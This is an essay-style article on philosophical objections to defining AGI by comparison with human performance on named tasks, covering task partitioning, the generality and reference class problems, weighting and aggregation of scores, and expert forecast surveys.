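# Philosophical Objections to Defining Intelligence by Comparison with Human Performance on Named Tasks

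## What a human-comparison definition says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, unlike narrow AI, such as a chess program, which handles only one kind of task. Researchers and companies have proposed many human-comparison definitions of AGI, which count a system as intelligent, or intelligent to some degree, when its scores on named tasks match a human standard. The philosophical objections to these definitions concern the tasks, weights, categories and people used in the comparison, and what a good result would prove about the system.

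The comparison with people is as old as the term "artificial general intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg independently coined the term again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. That book described AGI without mentioning people, as a system with some self-understanding and self-control that solves varied problems and learns to solve problems unknown to it at its creation. The human comparison nevertheless became the standard way to explain the idea.

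### The common form

Whoever writes a human-comparison definition has to choose tasks, sort them into categories, and decide how much each category counts. They must also choose the people who set the standard, a scale for comparing the machine with those people, and the score at which the machine counts as human-level.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, describe nearly the same procedure in order to criticise it. They imagine a taxonomy of task types, a weight for each type, a score on each, and a formula that turns the scores into one number. In symbols, if Sₖ is the system's score in category k and wₖ is the weight of that category, the simplest rule calls the system human-level when

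w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + wₙSₙ ≥ θ,

where θ is the score that the human standard sets. Other rules are possible. A strict one demands that the system reach the standard in every category, and a looser one demands only that it do so on some large share of the tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also mention a nonlinear formula, which would keep the total low if the system were hopeless at something important, however well it did elsewhere.

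Few published definitions fill in every part of this form. The others usually use a word such as "most" or "virtually" in place of a missing part.

### Five definitions

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote it, the definition became an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Neither version gives a list of domains or a rule for how many a system may miss, but the breadth requirement still excludes some candidates. Bostrom denied in 1998 that companies or the scientific community are superintelligences, partly because they are not intellects and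 partly because they do worse than a single brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation in the case of the scientific community.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Which tasks count therefore depends on their market value. The charter does not specify what unit of work to count or which humans the system must outperform. It also requires autonomy, which is not a score on a task. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeated the company's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity but did not define AGI.

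*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", replaced the single threshold with a series of performance levels. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly outperforms an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The comparison group depends on the task. For English writing, it includes only adults who are literate and fluent in English. The paper treats breadth separately from performance. To be a Competent AGI, a system must reach the Competent level on most cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills, but it need not perform physical tasks.

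The Levels therefore need two thresholds, a percentile on each task and a share of tasks on which the system must reach it. Morris and colleagues fixed the percentile and left the share open. They expected the share to be very high but probably not 100%, since individual people also do better at some tasks than others. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI, because these systems were Competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most tasks. They also matched earlier definitions of AGI to their levels and found that the definitions differed widely. Legg's description of AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do fits the Competent level best, while the definition in OpenAI's charter fits Virtuoso.

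Two more recent proposals are far more specific. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as any AI system able to match or exceed a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", that is, in the breadth and the depth of its skills. To make this measurable they turn to Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a hierarchy of human abilities that psychologists derived from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together. From it they take ten domains:

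- general knowledge, such as science and history
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning about unfamiliar problems
- working memory, for information in current use
- long-term memory storage, or retaining what one has learned
- long-term memory retrieval, or recalling it accurately
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Hendrycks and colleagues give each of the ten domains 10% of the total to favour breadth, then divide the domains further. Within general knowledge, for example, common sense, science, social science, history and culture carry 2% each. A score of 100% signifies AGI, so a system must earn full marks in all ten domains. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. The standard is what one well-educated person can often do. It excludes the pooled knowledge of all such people, as well as motor skills and specialised professional know-how.

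Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, arrive at a different set of ten categories. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the basic faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total score, but Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately from the ten categories because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

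Their protocol gives the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the system and to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each faculty, the evaluators calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. The result is an ability profile, which lists a score for each faculty but no overall score. A system below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, although Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny even then, since no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. Morris, Legg and Allan Dafoe worked on both Google DeepMind papers, whose human standard changed from adults skilled at the task in 2023 to adults with at least an upper secondary education in 2026.

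| Definition | Tasks and categories | Weights | Human standard | What the system must reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (superintelligence) | "Virtually all domains of interest", with no list | None given | Humans; in 1998, the best human brains | A level far above them |
| OpenAI (charter) | Economically valuable work | None beyond "most" | Humans, unspecified | Better performance than theirs, with high autonomy |
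| Morris and colleagues | Cognitive and metacognitive tasks, with no list | None beyond "most" | For most levels, adults with the relevant skill | A percentile that rises with each level |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten domains based on CHC theory | 10% each | A well-educated adult | 100% |
| Burnell and colleagues | Ten cognitive faculties | None, since there is no total | Representative adults with upper secondary education | A percentile on each faculty, with no single pass mark |

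### Why compare machines with people

One reason to define general intelligence by comparison with humans is that they are a ready example. Hendrycks and colleagues call humans the only existing example. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would dispute that, since apes presumably have general intelligence too. It would be more careful to say that humans are the only example everyone agrees on. That is a good reason to think that a machine able to do everything people can do would be generally intelligent, but a much weaker reason to think that a machine unable to do some of those things would not be, because a single agreed example cannot show which of its features are essential. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) goes further and rejects the equation of AGI with human-level AI, arguing that humans are not general intelligences.

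The other reason is practical. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that the criteria for AGI keep shifting as machines master tasks that people once thought required human intellect. Burnell and colleagues add that, without a measure, observers underestimate or overhype current systems and policymakers have little information to guide their decisions. Morris and colleagues argue that shared levels would let researchers compare models and assess their risks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report that Goertzel regards AGI as an abstract notion with no intrinsic link to human characteristics. In his view, people focus on human level because it is a concrete target, which makes evaluation easier.

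These are sound reasons for having a fixed standard, and a human one has the advantage that evaluators can recruit people and test them. However, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes definitions of this kind as unstable, because whoever makes a claim can add or remove tasks afterwards. Even a stable standard might measure something other than intelligence.

### Definitions, tests and indicators

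How serious an objection is depends on whether the comparison with people is meant as a definition, a test or an indicator of intelligence. A definition states what intelligence is. A test is a procedure for finding out whether something is intelligent, and an indicator is evidence that makes it more likely that something is intelligent.

Acids illustrate the difference between a definition, a test and a rough indicator. On one standard definition, an acid is a substance that donates protons. Litmus paper is a test for acids, and a sour taste is a rough indicator that works well enough for lemons and vinegar. The difficulty of reading litmus paper in red wine is a fault in the test and doesn't count against the definition.

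Writers on AGI often switch between these roles. Morris and colleagues offer a definition but decline to propose a benchmark, though they describe what one should contain. They also discuss five tasks that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed as a test of AGI, including understanding a novel and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. They observe that failing some of these tasks might show that a system is not an AGI, but that it is unclear whether passing all five would show that it is. Burnell and colleagues present their framework as a starting point for measurement and say it is not a definitive account of cognition.

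*A Definition of AGI* is harder to classify. Its sentence about the well-educated adult is a definition, and its ten domains look like a test of whether a system meets that definition. But if a score of 100% is AGI, the test is part of the definition. For example, one item under reading and writing is knowledge of English usage, and an educated adult who writes only Mandarin would lose marks on it. Nobody thinks such a person lacks general intelligence, so this is a counterexample if the ten domains define it. If they are only a test, translating the items would fix the problem.

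A system can also score well because the answers were in its training data. This is a problem with the test rather than the definition, which is why Burnell and colleagues ask for private test items that no system has seen. Scores can be useful as indicators even if the definition is wrong. The rise from 27% for GPT-4 to 57% for GPT-5 may be decent evidence that GPT-5 is more capable, whether or not either score measures a distance to AGI.

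A defender of these definitions can therefore answer many objections by retreating to the claim that the list of tasks was only ever a test of general intelligence. That retreat is legitimate, but the defender must then explain what general intelligence is, apart from a good score.

### Human-level and human-like

A system is human-level at a task if it performs as well as the human standard, and human-like if it does the task in a similar way to people. A pocket calculator is far above human level at arithmetic but does not do sums the way a person does.

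Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a related distinction between outward and inward familiarity. An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it acts like us on tasks that call for intelligence, and inwardly familiar if the same cognitive mechanisms produce the behaviour. Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages, tests outward familiarity in conversation. A system can perform at human level without being outwardly familiar, because it could equal the average person's score on every test and still make mistakes that no person would make.

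Most of the five definitions concern only how well a system performs. Bostrom left open how a superintelligence works and whether it is conscious. Morris and colleagues make "capabilities, not processes" the first of their six principles. They think the success of today's language models, which do not learn as people do, suggests that AGI need not copy the brain. Burnell and colleagues also score what a system accomplishes, regardless of how it does so.

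Hendrycks and colleagues are less clear on this point. They want to know whether machines have the underlying abilities that people have, and they distrust general tasks that a system might solve through "compensatory strategies". But a system that gets the right answers through such strategies is human-level at the task, and marking it down for using them means requiring it to be human-like. The objection that a machine does not think as people do counts against a definition only if the definition requires human-like thinking, or if the critic can show that how a system reaches its answers matters to intelligence.

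### Natural kinds, constructs and operational definitions

Some of the objections depend on the idea of a natural kind, a grouping that reflects a division in the world and supports inference from some members to others. Gold is the usual example, because a chemist who has measured the melting point of one pure sample can predict that of the next. Things that fit in a shoebox also form a group, but knowing one of them reveals little about the rest. If general intelligence is a natural kind, good performance on some tasks is a reason to expect it on others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that it is one. They see no clear reason to treat vision and verbal puzzle-solving as parts of one unified ability, and they suspect that people invented any such grouping and could have drawn it differently.

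A construct is an attribute that nobody can observe directly and that researchers infer from test scores. For example, psychologists infer the capacity of working memory, a construct, from how many digits a person can repeat back. Any such test raises the question of whether it measures the intended construct, which psychologists call construct validity. Burnell and colleagues list this among the main sources of uncertainty in their method, since a set of reasoning problems may not measure reasoning alone.

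An operational definition equates the meaning of a term with a measurement procedure. If "intelligence" just means the score on a certain set of tests, it makes no sense to ask whether those tests measure intelligence, and a new set of tests defines a new attribute. When writers on AGI speak of "operationalizing" the concept, they usually mean only finding a way to measure what the definition has already picked out, so one can still ask whether the measure is valid.

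The claim that a machine has reached human level depends on a series of choices, which can be examined in order. The first is how to divide performance into tasks, because "most tasks" means nothing until somebody has decided what counts as one task. The second is how to weight and add up the scores. The third is which ability categories to use. These may not mark real divisions among human abilities, and even if they do, they may not fit machines. The fourth is which people and which scale to use when turning raw scores into a verdict of "human level". The remaining question is what we can infer from that verdict about the mind, if there is one, behind the performance.

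## Deciding what counts as one task

The definitions from Morris and colleagues and from OpenAI's charter both rely on the word "most", so both need a task partition, a way of dividing what people do into separate tasks that can be counted. The objection is that what people do does not come already divided into tasks.

Suppose a system answers, in French, a customer's complaint about a late parcel. It has written a French letter, handled a complaint, apologised on behalf of a company and done clerical work. The philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson argued that a single human action has many true descriptions. The system's letter can be grouped with love letters and job applications as a French letter, or with angry telephone calls in German as a handled complaint. A system might be excellent at French letters and poor at complaints. This letter is an example of both tasks, so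 it does not by itself settle which one the system has performed.

### The generality problem

Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, face a similar problem. According to process reliabilism, a belief is justified if and only if the process that produced it reliably leads to true beliefs. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, ask which process that is. In their example, Smith, who has good eyesight and knows the common trees, looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple near the house. The events in her eyes and brain happened only once, so they have no success rate. Only a type of process can be reliable, and this process belongs to endlessly many types. It is a case of forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable, and of recognising a maple by its leaves, which is more reliable. Because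 a window pane is a solid obstruction, it is also a case of naming the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is usually unreliable. Until reliabilists say which type counts, they can't use their theory to determine whether Smith's belief is justified.

The same reasoning applies to ability if we replace types of process with tasks. A single correct answer has no success rate until we group it with other answers, and different groupings give different rates.

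Weatherson, in *The Temporal Generality Problem*, finds a similar difficulty one step earlier, because there is no single process that counts as the one that produced a belief. For a machine, the question is where a performance begins and ends. When a coding agent repairs a program, the performance might be the one line it changed, the hours it spent finding the fault, or the whole project, including the decision that this fault was worth repairing. A system could be better than most programmers at writing the one-line fix but worse than most at carrying out the whole project.

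Conee and Feldman set conditions for a solution that also work well for tasks. A solution must be principled, so one cannot choose a type case by case to fit the verdict one already favours. They compare talk of "the relevant type" of process to the claim that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, which is empty if we can recognise suitability only by looking at the winners. A list of tasks chosen because current machines cannot do them has the same fault. A solution must also give defensible verdicts, and it must not presuppose what it is supposed to explain. A reliabilist who recognised only two types of process, believing on adequate evidence and believing on inadequate evidence, would in effect have given up reliabilism. Likewise, defining intelligence as success at "tasks that require intelligence" is true but uninformative.

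Everyday names for tasks are usually too broad to meet these conditions. A person can tell at a glance that there is a tree in the garden but not how many leaves it has, yet both count as "seeing what is in the garden". Narrower names help up to a point, but if a task contains only one question, success at it means very little. A program that prints 99,242 whatever the input has a perfect record at the task of multiplying 347 by 286. Conee and Feldman similarly point out that if a process is so narrow that it can produce only one belief, and that belief is a necessary truth, the process counts as perfectly reliable even when the believer was guessing.

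Science doesn't pick out one grouping either. Smith's process is electrochemical, organic, perceptual and visual, and each description figures in the laws of some science. Conee and Feldman give the example of a pot of water boiling at sea level, which is a case of water boiling at that pressure, of water boiling at some pressure or other, and of a liquid boiling. All of these are physically real. Psychology might do better by finding natural kinds of ability, but that question is more about categories than about single tasks.

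Conee and Feldman call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak". The problem is somewhat less serious for human-comparison definitions than for reliabilism, because a reliabilist needs one type for each belief, whereas an evaluator can report a system's success under several groupings and let the reader choose. But the evaluator must choose a grouping to say whether the system succeeds at most tasks.

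A defender might also answer that everyone faces this problem. Michael Bishop argued that every theory of justification needs a solution to the generality problem, and Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, replied that some theories don't need one. The defender's answer has some force for ability, since "she can swim" is as vague about waves and distance as "it can write" is about genre. But a definition that includes "most tasks" requires a count of tasks, which people don't need in order to say that a friend can swim.

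### The mix of questions inside a task

Two evaluators can agree on the name of a task and still disagree about what it includes. Philosophers of probability know this as the reference class problem. Say a sixty-year-old man belongs to three classes: men his age, smokers and men in his occupation. An insurer estimating his chance of living to eighty gets a different figure from each class's records. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects versions of all the main interpretations of probability, although many philosophers had treated it as a difficulty only for the view that probabilities are frequencies.

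Take a system that gets 95% of three-digit multiplications right and 10% of eight-digit ones. If a share p of the questions on a test has three digits and the rest have eight, its expected score is

0.95p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.85p.

To score 90%, the system needs a test on which 16 of every 17 questions have three digits. Suppose the human standard is a person with pencil and paper who gets 80% of the three-digit questions right and, with more patience than the machine, 60% of the eight-digit ones. Which of them is better at multiplication then depends on who wrote the test:

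| Share of three-digit questions | System's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.5% | 62% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 70% |
| 95% | 90.75% | 79% |

The system overtakes the person when about 77% of the questions have three digits, even though neither the system nor the person has changed and the task is still called "multiplication".

Two reasonable ways of choosing a neutral mix of questions give opposite answers about whether the system can multiply. The first gives every possible question an equal chance of selection. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers and about 8 quadrillion pairs of eight-digit numbers, so this test would almost never include a three-digit question, and the system would score 10%. The second draws the questions from multiplications that people actually do, which in a shop would put the score close to 95%.

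Hájek's remedy is to treat all probability as relative to a condition. The man then has no unconditional chance of reaching eighty, only a chance given that he smokes, or given his occupation. In the example, the success rate is 95% given three digits and 10% given eight, which is accurate and complete. Hájek concedes that a practical problem remains, because anyone who has to act on a probability must still decide which condition to use. An evaluator faces this problem when deciding which questions belong on the test.

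More data would help only in part. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, argue that statistical methods can reduce the reference class problem for someone making many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for someone seeking one individual's probability. With a large enough bank of questions, an evaluator could discover that the system's errors depend on the number of digits, or on how often it has to carry. She would then know where to expect mistakes, but not what proportion of long and short problems makes up multiplication.

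### Same answers, different procedures

"The same task" is also ambiguous about the level of description. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe an information-processing system: the function it computes, the procedure it uses to compute that function, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. Two agents can agree at one level and differ at the next. For example, one program might multiply column by column, as children learn to do at school, while another looks up the answer in a stored table covering all 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers. Both compute the same function on three-digit numbers and get the same marks, but only the first can also multiply four-digit numbers.

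Conee and Feldman give a human version of this case. Smith and Jones both see the notches along the edge of an elm leaf and conclude that the tree is an elm. Smith knows what elm leaves look like. Jones has decided, for no reason, that the magic number for elms is nine, and he gets nine by counting the notches and dividing by six. As long as they look only at elms of this kind, their inputs and outputs match.

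Morris and colleagues would count the two multiplication programs as equals on the three-digit test, since they score capabilities and not processes. This is consistent, but it makes the range of questions matter even more. The programs compute the same function on three-digit numbers but different functions on all numbers, so an evaluator who says they do "the same task" has already decided which numbers the task covers. An evaluator who cares about procedure will say that one program multiplies and the other only looks up answers. The word "task" fits both usages equally well, so anyone who uses it in a definition should state which one they mean.

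### What happens when surveys ask about all tasks

Researchers have long asked experts for AI forecasts in terms that presuppose a way of counting tasks. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 how much of the work humans are paid to do machines could feasibly take over. The median answer was 21.5% of tasks. A 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) defined human-level machine intelligence as machines collectively doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Neither percentage means much without a rule for what counts as one task, since cleaning a hotel room could be counted as one task or as a dozen.

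The best-known surveys of this kind come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. Some of them said when they expected unaided machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others said when they expected the same of every occupation. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. (These are the years in which the average of the respondents' probability curves reaches 50%, which is not the same as the median of their answers.)

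If occupations consist of tasks, the date for all occupations should be no later than the date for all tasks, because machines that did every task better and more cheaply would already be doing every occupation. The forecasts nevertheless put occupations later. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising, and it was more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds too. AI Impacts collected answers for the next round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the new dates are 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations. Both dates are earlier than in the previous round, but they are still 56 years apart.

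One possible explanation for the gap between the forecasts is that "task" makes people think of self-contained pieces of work, while "occupation" also includes the work that connects them, such as noticing what needs doing and deciding what to leave until tomorrow. If so, the respondents who considered "every task" left some tasks out without realising it. This is plausible, but the surveys do not establish it, because the two questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those who answered about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a hard case first may well lead people to forecast a later date. Grace and colleagues say they do not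 know what accounts for the gap.

They also ran a cleaner experiment on wording in the same survey. They asked a random half of the respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. For the "every task" milestone, the first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away and the second group's 34 years away. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that earlier rounds had already shown such sensitivity, which is why the surveys keep every version of a question. Some of the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations may therefore have nothing to do with how people count tasks, but nobody should read a forecast about "all tasks" as a forecast about all jobs.

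### Lists that change once a machine succeeds

Lists of tasks also change over time, and critics suspect they change for a bad reason. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Deni Ellis Béchard recounts that chess was treated as a sign of thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, after which it mattered less to discussions of intelligence. When GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, few newspapers took notice. Béchard reports Douglas Hofstadter's explanation that people dismiss an ability as merely mechanical once a machine acquires it, in order to keep something special for themselves.

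The generality problem offers a less psychological explanation of why people stopped treating chess as strong evidence of intelligence. Before 1997, they described a good game of chess as planning ahead, judging a complicated position and outwitting an opponent, so it seemed to be evidence of broad mental abilities. Afterwards, they described it as playing chess. Both descriptions had always been accurate. People learned from Deep Blue that a machine could succeed at chess without being able to plan or outwit anyone away from the board, so success at chess was weaker evidence of those broad abilities than they had supposed.

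Revising a list of tasks is reasonable when success at one of them turns out not to show what it was meant to show, just as chemists would stop using an indicator that changed colour in plain water. Revision is suspicious when the critic never said what success was meant to show, because the critic can then discard any task after seeing the result. A defender of human-comparison definitions can guard against this by publishing the list and its rationale before testing, as Hendrycks and colleagues do with their ten domains. A later critic then has to show that the rationale failed. Publishing in advance can remove the instability that *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* criticises, but it settles on one of many possible ways to divide up the tasks without showing that it is the right one.

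### Tasks without end

Justin Smith-Ruiu, a philosopher writing in The Hinternet (2025), argues that no list of the intellectual tasks humans can perform could ever be complete. He starts from the common definition of AGI as a system that can perform any such task. In March 2025 ChatGPT was good at helping him with Russian but bad at helping him with Karakalpak, a Turkic language with some 870,000 speakers. Speaking Karakalpak is an intellectual task that people perform, so by this definition ChatGPT was not yet AGI. But Karakalpak blends gradually into neighbouring languages, and there may be a village whose speech nobody has classified. Speaking as those villagers do is also a task people can perform, and so is speaking the private language of a family or couple, such as that of twin boys who call cows "bows". A task does not become more real when more people perform it, so Smith-Ruiu concludes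 that anyone who declares AGI achieved is deciding arbitrarily where to stop.

Smith-Ruiu's argument depends on the assumption that an AGI must already be able to perform every task. It does not depend on his example of ChatGPT's Karakalpak, which will date quickly, as he expected. In a follow-up for The Hinternet, he granted that defenders of AGI do not mean this, and that they would do better to speak of a system able in principle to learn any intellectual task a human could do. Such a system would not need to know the village's speech in advance, as long as it could work it out on encountering it, as a linguist might. This answers the argument from endless tasks, but it defines AGI by the ability to learn, and an evaluator still has to choose which unfamiliar tasks to set.

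## Weighting the tasks and adding up the scores

Even if evaluators agree on a list of tasks, they have to decide how much each task counts. Giving every task the same weight can favour some abilities over others, depending on how the evaluators divide the tasks. If they count arithmetic as two tasks and conversation as one, arithmetic gets twice the weight, and that can change who comes first.

### How splitting a task can change the winner

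Suppose a machine scores 90 in arithmetic and 40 in conversation, and a person scores 60 and 80. The person leads on average by 70 to 65. An evaluator then splits arithmetic into two tasks, addition and multiplication, and the machine scores 90 on both while the person scores 60 on both. The machine now leads by 73.3 to 66.7. A second evaluator could then split conversation into small talk, argument and negotiation, again with unchanged scores, which would put the person back in front by 72 to 60.

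The same thing can happen with any two agents if each beats the other at something. Call the agents A and B, and call A's score minus B's score on a task A's margin. Under equal weights, A has the higher average whenever its margins add up to more than zero. Let D be the sum of the margins on the original list, and suppose that A wins some task by a points. If an evaluator splits that task into m parts with unchanged scores, the single margin of a becomes m margins of a, and the sum becomes

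D + (m − 1)a.

Since a is positive, the sum rises above zero once m is large enough, however far behind A was at the start. In the example, D is −10 and a is 30, so splitting arithmetic in two was enough to put A first. B also wins some task, by b points. If the evaluator splits that task into m parts instead, the sum is D − (m − 1)b, which falls below zero once m is large enough. So an evaluator can put either agent first without changing either agent's performance.

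The proof works even if the parts of a real task never have identical scores, as long as each agent's average over the parts equals its old score on the whole task. The margins on the m parts then still add up to m times a.

A better answer is to split a task's weight whenever the task is split. If arithmetic counts for half the total, addition and multiplication should count for a quarter each, and the person stays ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues do this inside their ten domains, where each of the five parts of mathematics carries 2%. Further splits within a domain therefore don't change their total, but it still depends on the decision to make mathematics a whole domain.

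Splitting a task can more easily change the result under definitions that use the word "most", because they have no weights to divide among the new tasks. Before the evaluator split arithmetic in two, the machine outperformed the person at one of the two tasks. Afterwards it outperformed the person at most of the tasks, two out of three.

### When the weights do not matter

One agent dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. No weighting can put the dominant agent behind, because it doesn't score lower on any task. If each agent does better on some task, the ranking depends on the weights, because a large enough weight on a task will put the agent that does better on it first.

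Even dominance can depend on how finely the evaluator divides the tasks. Suppose a better machine scores 90 in arithmetic and 85 in conversation, while the person scores 60 and 80, so the machine dominates. But its 85 might be the average of 95 for answering questions and 75 for noticing when someone is joking, while the person scores 75 and 85 on those two tasks. If the evaluator lists them separately, the machine no longer dominates. If the evaluator also splits joking into six kinds, with the same scores on each, and weights every task equally, the person comes first. Merging tasks cannot undo dominance, because an agent that does at least as well on every part also does at least as well on their average.

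GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 on the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published. It is level or ahead in all ten domains and on all 47 of the narrower abilities within them, so the claim that GPT-5 is the more capable of the two does not depend on the weights. (The narrower scores are in whole percentage points, so they could conceal some questions that only GPT-4 gets right.)

The weights also don't affect which systems score 100%, as long as every domain gets some weight, because a system must then get full marks in every domain to score 100%. The splitting argument therefore counts against reading 57% as a measure of how close GPT-5 has come to AGI, but not against Hendrycks and colleagues' threshold for AGI.

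### GPT-5's score under other groupings

GPT-5's ten domain scores, each out of 100, are:

- general knowledge, 90
- reading and writing, 100
- mathematics, 100
- on-the-spot reasoning, 70
- working memory, 40
- long-term memory storage, 0
- long-term memory retrieval, 40
- visual processing, 40
- auditory processing, 60
- speed, 30

Their average is 57. The other totals in the table below come from regrouping the paper's published scores and weighting every category on the new list equally. They do not appear in the paper.

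| Grouping | Categories | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 10 | 27% | 57% |
| Three memory domains merged | 8 | 28.8% | 64.6% |
| General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics merged | 8 | 18.8% | 47.1% |
| Mathematics split into its five named parts | 14 | 30.7% | 69.3% |
| All 47 narrower abilities counted equally | 47 | 27.0% | 53.7% |

GPT-5 necessarily stays ahead of GPT-4 in every row, but its total varies by 22 points. Some of these groupings are easier to defend than others. Merging the memory domains is reasonable, and Google DeepMind's 2026 framework has a single faculty called memory. Merging general knowledge, literacy and mathematics can also be defended, since people learn much of all three at school. Splitting mathematics is harder to justify, because algebra would then count for as much as all of visual processing. The last row gives Hendrycks and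 colleagues some support, since the most detailed list produces totals close to the published ones. The agreement is partly luck, though, because the number of named parts varies from two for memory retrieval to ten for speed.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate much of this. They call their weights one of many possible configurations and say that others could be reasonable. They also warn that the total could mislead, because a system could score 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the ability profile along with the total.

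The total also leaves out any performance above the human standard, because no domain can contribute more than its 10%. A careful student and a system that proves new theorems could both get full marks in mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues say that current systems are "far smarter" than well-educated people on some specific tasks, but the scores cannot show by how much. They have a good reason for the cap, since without it a calculator that scored 1,000 in mathematics and nothing in the other nine domains would average 100. But the cap is also a weighting decision, because it gives no weight to improvement beyond human level.

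In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the framework still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57%, which does not show how its successors would do.

### Penalising uneven scores

An ordinary average lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that general intelligence doesn't work like this, because abilities depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory, for instance, and learning needs durable long-term memory. He therefore replaces the ordinary average with a family of generalized means. If s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores, written as fractions between 0 and 1, the generalized mean with exponent p is

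Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p give the weakest scores more influence. The formula above is undefined at p = 0, so Fourati uses the value it approaches as p nears 0, which is the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the n scores). At p = −1 the result is the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score. A system that scores 100% in one domain and 25% in another would get 62.5% from the ordinary average, 50% from the geometric mean, 40% from the harmonic mean and 25% from the lowest score.

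Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, so that a system needs balanced scores to do well. On this measure GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%. GPT-5's ordinary average, by his calculation, is 58%, a point above the total that Hendrycks and colleagues now give. Its score drops so far mainly because of its zero for long-term memory storage. The geometric mean of any list that includes a zero is zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces any zero with one in a million, which he says is small enough not to affect the scores.

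The floor does affect the result. With Hendrycks and colleagues' domain scores and Fourati's floor of one in a million, GPT-5's geometric mean is about 15%. A floor of one in a billion would make it 8%, and a floor of 1% would make it 39%. Raising the floor to 1% would also raise the combined measure from about 23% to about 36%. Nobody has measured GPT-5's long-term memory to one part in a million, so its score depends largely on a number Fourati chose for convenience.

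Generalized means do not solve the splitting problem either, and they can make it worse, because a mean that heavily penalizes low scores depends heavily on which weaknesses get their own category. If we merge the three memory domains, GPT-5 no longer has a zero, because its score for memory as a whole is about 27%. Its geometric mean then rises from about 15% to 58%, while its ordinary average rises by less than eight points.

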